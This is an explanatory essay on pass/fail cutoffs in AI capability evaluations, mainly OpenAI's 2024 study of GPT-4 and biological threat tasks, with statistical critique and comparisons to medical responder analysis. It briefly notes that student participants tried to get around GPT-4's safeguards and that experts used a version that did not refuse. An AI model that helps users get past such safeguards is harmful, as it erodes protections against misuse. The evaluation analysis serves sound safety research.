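# Threshold analyses in AI capability evaluations: what is lost when scores become pass or fail, and how cutoffs are chosen

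## Scores, cutoffs and capability evaluations

A threshold analysis counts how many scores reach a chosen value instead of using the scores themselves. For example, a teacher might report that 14 of 30 pupils passed an exam rather than report the average mark. Threshold analyses are used in AI safety because developers and governments want yes-or-no answers, such as whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release, but the tests often produce graded results. In 2024, OpenAI studied whether GPT-4 helped people with tasks involved in creating a biological threat. It marked their answers out of 10, and part of its analysis counted the participants who scored 8 or more.

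Statisticians use the term "dichotomisation" for turning a graded score into one of two values, such as pass or fail. AI researchers also call it "binarisation". The cutoff is the score that separates a pass from a fail, and the pass rate is the share of participants or runs that reach it. Medicine has used cutoffs for far longer than AI research has. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* defines a cutoff as a rule for sorting a graded value into categories, such as sorting HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose control, into below 6%, 6 to 7%, and above 7%. The definition covers only numbers that the outcome itself depends on, not those that only help a reader see what counts as high or low.

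### Two forms of capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system, or a person using it, can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform "and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions". Competence is therefore a matter of degree, and any score is specific to the conditions of the test.

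In the simpler form of evaluation, a model attempts tasks by itself, such as questions, programming problems or longer jobs that require several steps and the use of software tools. A program or a human grader then scores each attempt, or run. A fixed set of such tasks with a standard way of scoring is a benchmark. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which covers tests for help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, says that automated testing of this kind is broad and reproducible but a poor model of the back-and-forth of real misuse. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, says that benchmarks suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources but cannot meet every objective of evaluation. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*,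 Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks both overstate and understate what a deployed system can do, because they favour tasks that designers can specify precisely, grade automatically and run cheaply.

The other form is the uplift study, in which researchers randomly assign people to work on a task with or without a model and compare how the two groups do. Uplift is how much better people perform with the model than without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from people who do not, and those differences could produce better results even if the model didn't help. The comparison group usually keeps its ordinary tools, especially the internet, so that the study measures what the model adds to them.

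Red-teaming, another common method, often lacks such a comparison. Experts act as attackers and try to draw harmful output from a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that these exercises end as soon as the harmful output appears, and that reports on them rarely measure what a motivated person could have managed with a standard web search. Red-teaming also tends to produce descriptions of weaknesses, so analysts have no score to which they can apply a cutoff.

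*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies both forms of evaluation to a harmless task, reproducing computational results from published research. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives this task to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. An accompanying randomised study, with 20 papers and 5 human participants, compared work by hand with work alongside an agent. The agent reduced the time people took and helped them recover when they got stuck, effects that a benchmark score could not have shown. But the participants were also coauthors of the 2026 paper and knew when they had the agent, so their expectations may have affected the result. The group was also so small that the study provides little evidence about which fields of research benefit most.

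An uplift result also depends on who takes part and which model they use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews about such studies. If a study aims to find the most a model could add, most interviewees thought participants should have some training in AI tools or already know them. Such a study may also need a version of the model without its safeguards. A study of untrained people using the public version does not measure the most the model could add.

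The word "uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) defines it in terms of harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no people involved. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies an improvement, although the measured difference between two groups can be zero or negative.

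### One set of scores, two summaries

Suppose ten people attempt a task using only the internet, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 10. In this invented example, the scores are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 9, and the mean is 5.2. With a cutoff of 8, two people pass, so the pass rate is 20%.

The value of every score affects the mean, but the pass rate depends only on which side of 8 each score falls. If the person who scored 2 had scored 7 instead, the mean would have risen to 5.7 and the pass rate would have stayed at 20%.

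Now suppose that ten other people attempt the same task with the internet and a model:

| Group | Scores | Mean | Pass rate (cutoff 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9 | 5.2 | 20% |
| Internet and model | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 6.9 | 20% |

The mean scores differ by 1.7 points, but the pass rates are the same. Most of the people with the model did better than most of the people without it, though the improvement stopped at 7. If a 7 is nearly as useful in practice as an 8, the model provided a large uplift that the pass rate doesn't show, but if answers below 8 are useless, it made no meaningful difference.

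Two groups can also have the same mean but different pass rates. If ten people all score 5, their mean is 5 and none of them pass. If five people score 2 and five score 8, the mean is still 5, but half of them pass.

### Terms from statistics

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. In the invented study it is about 2.1 points for the internet-only group and 1.1 for the group with the model, whose scores cluster around 7.

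An effect size is the size of the difference between groups. Analysts can report it in raw units, here 1.7 points, or divide it by the standard deviation to get a standardised effect size such as Cohen's d. The combined standard deviation of the two groups is also about 1.7, so d is about 1.0. *Problems and alternatives of testing significance using null hypothesis and P-value* favours raw units when they are meaningful in themselves, as hours of sleep are, and standardised effect sizes when they are not. Points on a grader's scale are not meaningful in themselves, and standardising them makes it possible to compare studies that marked answers differently.

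A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. It is about 0.04 for the two means in the table, which is "statistically significant" by the usual convention of a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the model is useless, and it does not measure the size of the effect, because it depends heavily on how many people took part. In an example from *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, two groups have means of 10 and 12 and standard deviations of 5. The p-value is 0.65 with 3 people in each group and 0.000001 with 300. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that such misreadings, including the belief that a significant effect must be large, are widespread even among people with advanced statistical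 training.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It rises with the number of participants and the effect size, and falls when the analyst demands a smaller p-value. If a model raised scores by one standard deviation, a study with ten people in each group would reach significance at the 0.05 level only about 56% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take 17 people in each group. A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a model adds nothing.

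A false alarm is declaring a threshold crossed when it has not been, and a miss is failing to declare it crossed when it has been. When statisticians compare two groups, they call finding a difference where none exists a type I error, and failing to find a real difference a type II error. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the conventional limits as 5% for type I and 20% for type II, so researchers who follow the convention accept a risk of missing a real effect that is four times their risk of reporting a false one. *Principles of sample size calculation* explains that false findings are the greater concern in medicine because they can change how doctors treat patients. The same ranking may not suit a test for dangerous capabilities, where a miss could mean that a developer releases a model without the safeguards it needs.

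### Four places to cut

On the way from one graded answer to a decision about a model, people may cut a graded quantity at four places:

1. The answer or run. A score becomes a pass or a fail, as when 8 out of 10 counts as a pass and 7 does not.
2. The comparison. An analyst declares the difference between two groups, or between two models, significant or not significant, usually according to whether the p-value is below 0.05.
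3. The model's result on a test. Evaluators fix a value for the test as a whole, such as 60% of tasks solved, and ask whether the model reaches it.
4. The safety policy. A developer names a level of ability, called a capability threshold, that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it.

These are separate choices, often made by different people, and a good argument for one does not justify another. A biologist may have sound reasons to treat answers below 8 as useless, but those reasons do not settle how many people would have to score 8 before a developer should act, or how sure an analyst should be that the model made the difference. Using a cutoff at one step also does not require using one at the step before. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline from cancer research, accepts that doctors need categories to make decisions but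 stresses that the statistical analysis does not need them. An AI evaluator could likewise keep every score on its full scale and apply a single cutoff at the end.

Cutoffs can depend heavily on convention. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the p-value threshold for novel claims about the effects of AI at 0.005 instead of 0.05, and recommends that researchers describe their evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of "significant" or "non-significant". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against treating uplift as a single yes-or-no inference, and recommends several well-defined measurements of success at key points of a laboratory procedure.

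Capability thresholds differ from the other three because developers often write them in words, and someone then has to decide which test results count as reaching them. They appear in what Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents in which a developer commits to particular safety or security measures if its systems reach predefined levels. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. Evaluations provide evidence on whether a model has reached such a level, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that evaluations test what models can do and do not directly measure the risk the models pose.

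Much of the confusion arises because people call all four cuts "thresholds". They also use "risk threshold" for a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and may depend on much more than capability. A statement that a model "stayed below the threshold" could refer to any of these.

The same twenty invented scores can lead to different verdicts, depending on the criterion. With a cutoff of 8 for each answer, the two groups have the same pass rate, so there is no sign of uplift. On the full scale, the difference between the means is significant at the 0.05 level but not at 0.005. If the developer had required in advance a rise of at least 2 points in the mean, the observed rise of 1.7 would fall short. If the threshold in its safety policy were "substantial help to novices", someone would still have to judge whether 1.7 points is substantial and whether the ten people with the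 model were novices.

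## OpenAI's threshold analysis of GPT-4 and biological threats

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which OpenAI published on 31 January 2024, describes a study with 100 participants. OpenAI said it was the largest human study of how AI affects access to dangerous biological information. The company wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn it when a model gave people better access to such information than the internet already does. The study was part of OpenAI's work on its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

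### Design and average scores

Fifty of the participants were biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of the experts and half of the students to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet, which made four groups of 25. Each person worked alone on five tasks in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience in biosecurity, wrote one task for each of five stages in the creation of a biological threat. The tasks tested what people could find out and write down, and nobody did laboratory work.

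An expert from Gryphon scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a detailed rubric for each task, without knowing who had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores and an AI grader checked them again. Each answer received separate scores for accuracy (whether it contained all the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult people found it.

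OpenAI later set a threshold of 8 on the accuracy score. A 10 meant that the person had completed the task successfully. Someone who missed an early step received no credit for more advanced steps in the same part of the answer, because failing the early step would have made the later ones useless.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI suspected that part of the difference in completeness came from the length of model-written text, since people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. OpenAI found no clear difference in innovation, time or difficulty. None of the differences between people with and without GPT-4 was statistically significant by OpenAI's standard.

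The results for experts and students are hard to compare because the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* points out that the study therefore probably underestimates how much an unrestricted model would help students. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. A commenter on the same post observed that the experts did not do much better than the students, which could mean that the tasks rewarded skill at searching more than training in biology.

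Participants with access to GPT-4 also didn't have to use it. A small fraction never did, and OpenAI kept them in the analysis. If the model helped those who used it, including the non-users lowered the average uplift, but it also reflects how a real attacker might ignore a useful tool.

### Counting the scores of 8 or more

A higher mean does not show whether anyone came close to a dangerous answer. To judge whether the increase mattered in practice, OpenAI counted the participants who scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. It called this score "a threshold for increased concern".

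OpenAI chose a cutoff of 8 because, although in principle only a 10 indicates that a person could carry out the step, it thought it reasonable to worry about scores approaching 10 as well. This supports a cutoff somewhat below 10, but not 8 in particular. OpenAI offered no evidence that an answer scoring 8 is useful to an attacker while one scoring 7 is not. In an appendix, it repeated the analysis with cutoffs of 7, 9 and 10.

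For each task, OpenAI compared the two groups' pass rates with Barnard's exact test. The test starts by assuming that the model makes no difference, so both groups have the same chance of passing. That chance is unknown, so the test tries every possible value. For each value, it calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, and the highest of these probabilities is the p-value. The method suits small studies because it calculates the probabilities exactly, whereas common alternatives use approximations that need larger counts.

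OpenAI also counted on how many of the five tasks each person reached the cutoff. It used a t-test to compare the mean counts and a Mann-Whitney U test to compare their ranks.

At a cutoff of 8, more people passed with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but no difference was statistically significant. The results at 7 were similar. At both cutoffs, experts with GPT-4 passed more often than experts without it, and OpenAI described the effect sizes for their total passes as "moderately large", though these were not significant either. At 9 and 10, so few people passed four of the five tasks that the comparison was uninformative.

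Such a test can detect little when few participants pass. On one of the expert tasks, 1 of 25 experts passed without GPT-4 and 4 of 25 passed with it, according to figures that Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, took from OpenAI's table for a critique of the study in his newsletter. Fisher's exact test, a relative of Barnard's that treats the total number of passes as fixed, gives a p-value of about 0.17 for these figures when it is one-sided, which means it looks only for an improvement. With one pass in the group without GPT-4, six of the 25 experts with it would have had to pass for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Barnard's test is usually a little less strict, but the small number of passes limits it too.

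### The correction for multiple tests

An analyst who runs many tests will get some small p-values by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten tests, each must reach 0.005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%, but it also makes real effects harder to detect.

OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests on the mean scores for every measure, every task and both levels of expertise. Five measures, five tasks and two levels make 50 tests. The table shows what a correction costs in a study of this size, if the model truly raises scores by half a standard deviation:

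| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false finding, uncorrected | Level each test must reach after correction | Power to detect the effect, 25 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 8% |

The second column assumes that the tests are independent. OpenAI's tests were related because the same people produced all the scores, so the true chance of a false finding was lower than the table suggests. The Bonferroni correction is still valid for related tests, but stricter than necessary. With a correction for all 50 tests, OpenAI would usually have missed even a fairly large effect.

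OpenAI qualified its result in footnote C. If it had assessed only total accuracy, which combines the five tasks into one score for each person, it would not have adjusted for multiple comparisons, and "this difference would be statistically significant".

The footnote shows that one comparison, taken by itself, had a p-value below the usual cutoff, but it gives neither the p-value nor the group whose difference was significant. The Verge, quoted in *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, took the footnote to mean that GPT-4 gave all participants a significant advantage.

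The footnote probably refers to the experts, or to all 100 participants together, so it is poor evidence that the students gained anything. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided t-test reaches the 0.05 level when the observed difference is about 0.47 standard deviations. The experts' rise of 0.88 points would be large enough if the standard deviation of their average scores was below about 1.9 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale. The students' rise of 0.25 points would be large enough only if their standard deviation was no more than about 0.5, which would mean that most of them had almost the same average.

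It also does not change the threshold analysis, because it concerns total accuracy on the full scale, not the number of people who scored 8 or more. If it refers to the experts, the same answers gave a significant result when OpenAI compared total scores but not when it compared summed passes. Converting scores to pass or fail discards information, which makes such a reversal more likely, but the two results may not be strictly comparable. Any correction that OpenAI applied to the summed passes would also have made it harder for them to reach significance.

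### Marcus's statistical objections

Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. In his view, the correction is for "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever one succeeds. OpenAI began with an obvious hypothesis, that access to a model makes people more accurate, so it needed only one test. He concluded that the correction had led OpenAI, probably by accident, to underreport a significant result.

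He is right that a single test chosen in advance needs no correction, but OpenAI listed five measures of performance without naming total accuracy as the main one. If GPT-4 had saved people much time and left their accuracy unchanged, a reader could have called time the obvious measure to test. Choosing total accuracy after seeing the results could therefore favour a significant finding, even if the choice seems natural. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming total accuracy as its main outcome before the study began and correcting only the secondary tests. The uncorrected result is suggestive evidence of an effect, though the corrected result gives a weak reason to doubt it.

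Marcus also quoted an unnamed academic who expected that an analysis of covariance, which compares groups while adjusting for other differences between them, would find a "massively significant" effect. The academic's reason was that nine of the ten comparisons (five tasks each for experts and students) went in the same direction. Marcus did not report any such analysis, and the direction of the results does not show how large the differences were.

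Marcus made a similar argument about the threshold analysis. On each of the five tasks, more experts passed with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 0.03. He wrote that "even by that crude measure, the result is significant."

The five results are not independent, as coin flips would be, because the same 25 experts with GPT-4 and the same 25 without it did every task. If chance had put more of the skilled researchers in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to do better on all five tasks even if the model added nothing. The probability of getting five results in GPT-4's favour by chance therefore depends on how strongly results on the tasks are correlated. Assuming that the differences between the groups follow a normal distribution, a modest correlation of 0.2 between any two tasks raises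 the probability from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 13, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1 in 6. Neither would be significant at the 0.05 level.

OpenAI avoided this problem by summing each expert's passes, so a skilled expert counts only once. The test on those sums was not significant. Marcus also applied the coin argument only to the experts, for whom the pattern was complete. The result would look less surprising if he had counted the students too.

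Marcus offered another interpretation of the study, in which experts were "four times more likely to succeed" with GPT-4. This, his most striking figure, comes from the task described above, which 4% of experts passed without the model and 16% passed with it. The figures are correct, but only one expert passed without GPT-4, and if one more had, the ratio would have been two instead of four. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 6 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to 31 points in favour of GPT-4.

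Marcus also had ten tasks to choose from. If the model made no difference and each of ten independent comparisons had a 17% chance of producing a gap this large, at least one would do so about 85% of the time. The true figure would be lower because the comparisons are related, but a gap this large somewhere in the table would still be unremarkable. "Succeed" here also means a score of 8 or more, whereas OpenAI reserved 10 for successful completion.

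Some of his other points hold up better. A non-significant result does not prove that a model has no effect, and groups of 25 are small. He thought a larger study would have left no doubt about significance. That is right if the true uplift is near 0.88 points, but small studies give imprecise estimates, and a larger one might have found much less. He proposed a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would settle the arguments about correction and sample size.

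Marcus also complained that OpenAI reported neither its p-value nor the test it had used. He was right that footnote C lacks a p-value but wrong about the test, since OpenAI's main text names Barnard's test and its appendices name the t-test and the Mann-Whitney U test. He also called the cutoff arbitrary and doubted whether any score in the experiment corresponds to a danger in the real world.

### OpenAI's reservations about its own tests

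OpenAI had already conceded part of this in the study, where it warned against relying solely on statistical significance. Many of the usual methods guard mainly against false alarms, but OpenAI thought that misses could be much more serious in a test of model risk. It acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. It also said that nobody yet knew how much more access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain.

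These reservations make OpenAI's choice of correction hard to defend as the main analysis. A company that considers misses worse than false alarms has little reason to use a method that reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections for this reason, and asks researchers to report corrected and uncorrected p-values together with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Footnote C partly does this, but people who read only the main text would not see it.

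The same paper criticises uplift studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for weaknesses including small samples. It proposes that studies should have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If that effect were half a standard deviation, a study would need about 88 people in each group, or about 350 for OpenAI's four-group design. OpenAI kept the number low partly because of cost and partly because every participant learns something about biological threats, so a larger study spreads more of the information it is meant to protect. OpenAI also expected to repeat the evaluation and expected other developers to run their own, which would expose more people to that information.

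OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". "At most" is a claim about the largest effect the data allow, and a non-significant test cannot support it. If footnote C refers to the experts, the 95% confidence interval around their 0.88-point rise could extend to about 1.9 points, which might not be a mild uplift.

To support an upper limit, a researcher can use an equivalence test, which means deciding beforehand how large an effect would still be harmless and then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends this whenever a study finds no significant difference. OpenAI could not easily have passed such a test. It would have had to say how large a rise was harmless, and it had just explained that nobody knew. Even if it had decided that a rise of up to 1 point was harmless, the experts' observed rise of 0.88 would have been too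 close to that limit for groups of 25 to rule out a rise above 1 point.

Many readers nevertheless treated the result as evidence of safety. The newsletter article *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that the increases were not significant, then called the study evidence that GPT-4 is no more likely than web search to help someone build a bioweapon. The forum post has "no effect" in its title, but its text later includes the caveat that the sample was too small to detect small effects. OpenAI was more careful, concluding in its discussion section that the research version of GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats.

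### RAND's study and later evidence

A week before OpenAI published, Mouton and colleagues at RAND reported an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI summarised the study as concluding that language models did not increase access to information at that time.

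Both studies therefore had non-significant results, yet RAND concluded that there was "no increase" and OpenAI that there was "a possible increase for experts". OpenAI suggested that the difference could be because its experts had a model that did not refuse, its sample was larger, it scored answers differently, and its participants worked alone on much shorter tasks. Any of these could matter, but the two results do not contradict each other, because a small uplift could exist in both settings without either study being large enough to detect it.

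OpenAI ran a similar test on its next major model. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse requests, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports the results as pass rates. This time novices could also receive the unrestricted version, which removed one of the earlier study's main obstacles to comparing the two groups.

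Neither study is good evidence about current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4. Later uplift studies with newer models have found larger effects on written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology benchmarks as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists who wrote plans for carrying out a catastrophic biological scenario scored significantly higher with a model than with the internet alone, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

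Written answers don't show whether people could do the work, and researchers have begun to test that directly. Hong and colleagues did so in a 2026 laboratory trial with 153 novices. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also describes investment in laboratory studies in which novices attempt harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

Developers still draw firm conclusions from small studies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether an early version of the Beam model helped novices more than another model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a virus. The developer acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, but still concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. A small sample with an outlier leaves the effects of both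 models uncertain, and a comparison between two models cannot by itself show that neither helps.

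## Why evaluators turn scores into passes and fails

OpenAI already had the mean scores when it counted how many people scored at least 8. Evaluators have several reasons for adding such a count, most of them familiar from older debates in medicine and psychology. They can report the pass rate beside the full scores, base their conclusion mainly on it, or keep only the passes and fails. A reason for reporting a pass rate may not justify discarding the scores.

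### Responder analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call the same method responder analysis. They choose a threshold, count each patient who reaches it as a "responder", and compare the share of responders in the treatment and control groups. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) gives examples of thresholds, such as losing at least 5% of body weight in 12 weeks.

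The method became popular because a large trial can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter to any patient. Researchers therefore try to specify a minimal important difference, the smallest worthwhile difference. This can mean a change in one person or a difference between groups, and Dworkin (2009), writing about trials of treatments for chronic pain, warns that researchers often misunderstand the distinction. Suppose a patient's pain score must fall by 2 points for the change to be worthwhile. If half the patients improve by 2 points and the rest don't improve, the mean improvement is only 1 point. Someone who compared that mean with the 2-point standard would dismiss a treatment that helped half the patients.

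Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which Snapinn and Jiang quote, allows responder analyses for this reason. Under the draft, researchers should define a responder in advance and have evidence that meeting the definition is a real benefit. OpenAI offered no such evidence for its cutoff of 8, so the cutoff would not meet that standard.

Snapinn and Jiang object that responder analysis doesn't achieve its purpose. The usual test checks only whether the share of responders is higher in one group, so in a large enough trial even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, however demanding the definition of a responder. For example, if 4% of attempts pass without a model and 5% pass with it, a study with about 9,000 attempts in each group has a 90% chance of a significant result. Uplift studies are far smaller, but automated evaluations can be that large. Even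 with a strict cutoff for a pass, someone still has to decide how many extra passes would matter.

Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, calls "clinical relevance" a mantra that people chant to justify bad habits, and says that dichotomizing outcomes requires trials with at least 40% more patients.

### When only complete success counts

Some tasks are worthless unless finished. If a procedure has ten steps and fails without the last one, a person who completes nine has produced nothing, yet averaging across the steps gives that person nearly full marks. Senn accepts that some classifications are natural, such as whether a patient is cured of an infection. Snapinn and Jiang add cases where a value triggers an action, as when a test result determines whether a hospital admits a patient. They think a pass rate is then highly relevant, even if it reduces statistical power. But most cutoffs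 are arbitrary. With a cutoff of 5%, a weight loss of 4.9% counts as a failure, while losses of 5.1% and 20% count equally as successes.

Some tests of dangerous capabilities have a natural pass. For example, an attempt to break into a computer system either gains access or doesn't. On OpenAI's accuracy score, the natural pass was 10. If only complete success matters, 10 should have been the main cutoff, though on most tasks too few people reached it for a useful comparison. A rubric can also give little credit to useless partial answers without any cutoff, as OpenAI's did by withholding credit for steps that depended on a missed one.

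Even when an outcome is naturally pass or fail, it may not be the best one to analyse. Senn gives the example of a lung cancer trial that records whether each patient is alive at a fixed date. Everyone dies eventually, so a badly chosen date can hide a real difference in how long patients lived. He suggests analysing the time of death instead.

He makes a similar point about blood pressure, which doctors treat mainly because it leads to strokes, heart disease and other harm. A patient's exact blood pressure predicts a stroke better than a label of "high" or "normal" does, even though a stroke either happens or doesn't. A score on a written biology task is also a stand-in, in this case for whether an attacker would succeed or fail. Someone who scores 7 probably has a better chance of succeeding than someone who scores 3, but a cutoff of 8 treats them alike.

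A pass rate can therefore be the right main test when passing means that the person actually completed the task. The scores of those who failed are still worth keeping, because they show how close people came. Discarding them loses little information only when there are few intermediate scores. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) describe a similar exception in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. When researchers ask people how many cigarettes they smoke a day, many answer zero, so dividing the sample into smokers and non-smokers may be useful. They point out that even this division loses all information about how much the smokers smoke.

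### A few very high scorers

The best safety argument for a pass rate is that the danger may come from a few people who do extremely well, and a mean can hide them. Suppose one group has only the internet and another also has a model. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5, but the standard deviation is 1 without the model and 2 with it. About 1 person in 740 would score 8 or more without the model, compared with 1 in 15 with it. Comparing the means would not reveal this difference, however many people took part, because the means are the same.

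Snapinn and Jiang discuss the same pattern in medicine and agree that a responder analysis has more power in this case. They add that the result is hard to interpret, because equal means with a wider spread suggest that the treatment helped some patients and harmed others. A model could have the same mixed effect if it gave expert users better ideas but misled people who couldn't recognise its mistakes.

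A researcher who expects such a pattern has a good reason to make the pass rate the main test, but the full scores can be more informative. In the invented example, a study would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in pass rates with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. With only 25 people in each group, a test comparing the spread of the scores would detect the difference in spread about 95% of the time. That test is unreliable when scores are not normally distributed, and a wider spread could also come from more very low scores, so it makes sense to report the pass rate as well.

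A higher pass rate does not prove that a few people gained a lot. Suppose the model raises everyone's score by 1 point, from a mean of 5 to a mean of 6, and the standard deviation is 2 in both groups. With a pass mark of 8, the pass rate more than doubles, from 7% to 16%. Senn warns about this in medicine, where every patient could benefit equally and measurement error alone could divide them into responders and non-responders.

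The word "responder" also suggests that the treatment caused the improvement. Snapinn and Jiang imagine a trial in which 30% of patients respond to a drug and 30% respond to a placebo, so the drug probably caused none of the responses. Similarly, someone who scored 9 with GPT-4 might have scored 9 without it. Comparing the groups can estimate how many more people passed because of the model, but not which people they were.

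### Unequal steps and unreliable scores

An average makes sense only if the steps on a scale are roughly equal. An improvement from 2 to 5 raises the mean as much as one from 5 to 8, but may be much less useful. A cutoff avoids this problem because it requires only that higher scores are better.

Farrington and Loeber (2000), in *Some benefits of dichotomization in psychiatric and criminological research*, defended dichotomisation partly on similar grounds. They argued that most measures in their fields violate the assumptions behind the ordinary correlation coefficient, and that statistics for two-valued data are often more realistic. One such statistic is the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of passing (passes divided by fails) by another's. They tested the approach on data about 506 boys aged 13 and 14 in Pittsburgh. Neither cutting the variables in two nor moving the cutoffs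 greatly changed their conclusions about which factors best explained delinquency.

This is evidence that dichotomisation can be harmless, but the sample was about 20 times as large as each of OpenAI's four groups. The analysis also compared how much several factors mattered, and their ranking could stay the same despite a loss of precision that would hide a modest difference between two groups of 25.

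Researchers who distrust the mean can also use methods that keep every score and rely only on their order. One is the Mann-Whitney U test, which OpenAI used for its summed passes. Another, mentioned by Snapinn and Jiang, is the proportional odds model, which estimates how much a treatment raises the odds of reaching each successive score. It assumes the odds ratio is the same at every score, so on a ten-point scale it combines the evidence from all nine possible cutoffs. Snapinn and Jiang expect it to have considerably more power than a single cutoff. Unequal steps between scores are therefore a reason to report something besides the mean, but a pass rate is only one option.

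A related defence is that graders can't reliably distinguish a 6 from a 7 but can tell a good answer from a bad one. MacCallum and colleagues often heard this argument from other psychologists and tested it with simulated data. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of measurement error. When they split a measure at its median, its reliability fell from 0.8 to between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on how they defined a person's true score. The split removes small errors in scores far from the cutoff but magnifies errors near it, where a one-point error can turn a fail into a pass.

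### Yes-or-no decisions

A developer must eventually decide whether to release a model or strengthen its safeguards, so it may seem natural to turn its scores into passes and fails. *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split* (Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point about medicine, where symptoms vary by degree but a doctor has to decide whether they are bad enough to treat.

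Unlike the doctor, who decides about each patient, the developer makes one decision about the model and none about the participants. The developer can keep every participant's score, estimate the difference between the groups, and still get a yes or no by asking whether that difference exceeds a limit.

Snapinn and Jiang describe a test of whether a difference is greater than the minimal important difference, rather than just greater than zero. Statisticians sometimes call this "super superiority". Researchers seldom use it because it requires more participants. If a treatment truly raises scores by one standard deviation, Snapinn and Jiang calculate that a trial with 21 people in each group has a 90% chance of showing that the effect is above zero. To have the same chance of showing that it exceeds half a standard deviation, the trial would need 84 in each group. A developer worried about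 missing an important difference could reverse the burden of proof and strengthen its safeguards unless the data ruled one out.

Keeping the scores also lets the developer change the cutoff later. If better access to laboratory technology made answers scoring 6 useful to attackers, the developer could count how many reached 6, which would be impossible if it had recorded only who reached 8.

### Rules fixed in advance

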